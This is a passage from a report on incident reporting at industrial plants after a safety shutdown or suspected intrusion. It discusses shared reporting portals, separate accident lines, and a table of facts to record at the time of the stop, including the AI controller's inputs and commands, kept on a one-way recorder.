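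A shared reporting website would solve only some of these problems. If one law's deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident and another's from when it decides the incident is material, the company still has to track both. A central platform also collects details of unfixed flaws, which makes it an attractive target for attackers. The European Commission allows a CSIRT to delay sharing a notification with other CSIRTs in exceptional circumstances, on justified cybersecurity grounds. A plant that has cut its outside links may also be unable to open the website.

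The best arrangement is probably a single entry point for cybersecurity reports, using common definitions, and separate telephone lines for accidents. The chemical safety authority may need to send people to the site within the hour and should not have to wait for a form designed for software flaws. Each authority could then ask its own follow-up questions without asking again for the time, place and number of people hurt.

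### What to record at the moment of the stop

These reports all use the same few facts, many of which are lost within hours. Somebody other than the operator should write them down as the incident happens, on paper or a device outside the plant's network. Photographs of screens and gauges help, but ordinary phones can ignite flammable gas, so some plants need approved cameras.

| Record | Why it matters later |
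|---|---|
| The time of the stop, the clock used, and how far the plant's other clocks differ from it | Deadlines run in hours, and logs from different machines have to match |
| What triggered the stop, and who or what ordered it | Separates an SIS trip from a human decision or an intruder's command |
| What stopped, what kept running and what failed to respond | Shows which protections worked |
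| Readings on the screens, and readings taken at the equipment | A difference between them may be the first evidence of tampering |
| The AI model's version, last inputs, last commands and any warnings | Lets investigators reconstruct what the model did |
| Which network links were open, and when staff cut each one | Narrows down the intruder's route |
| Who was hurt, what escaped and who lost service | Determines which accident reports are due |
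| Who learned what, and when | Establishes when each deadline started |
| Every reset, repair or setting changed after the stop | Separates the intruder's changes from the staff's |

The AI data take little storage space. A controller that reads 3,000 sensors every five minutes, at 8 bytes a reading, produces less than 300 kilobytes an hour, or about 50 megabytes a week. A small recorder that receives the data through a one-way link could store months of readings and commands where neither the intruder nor the restoration could erase them.
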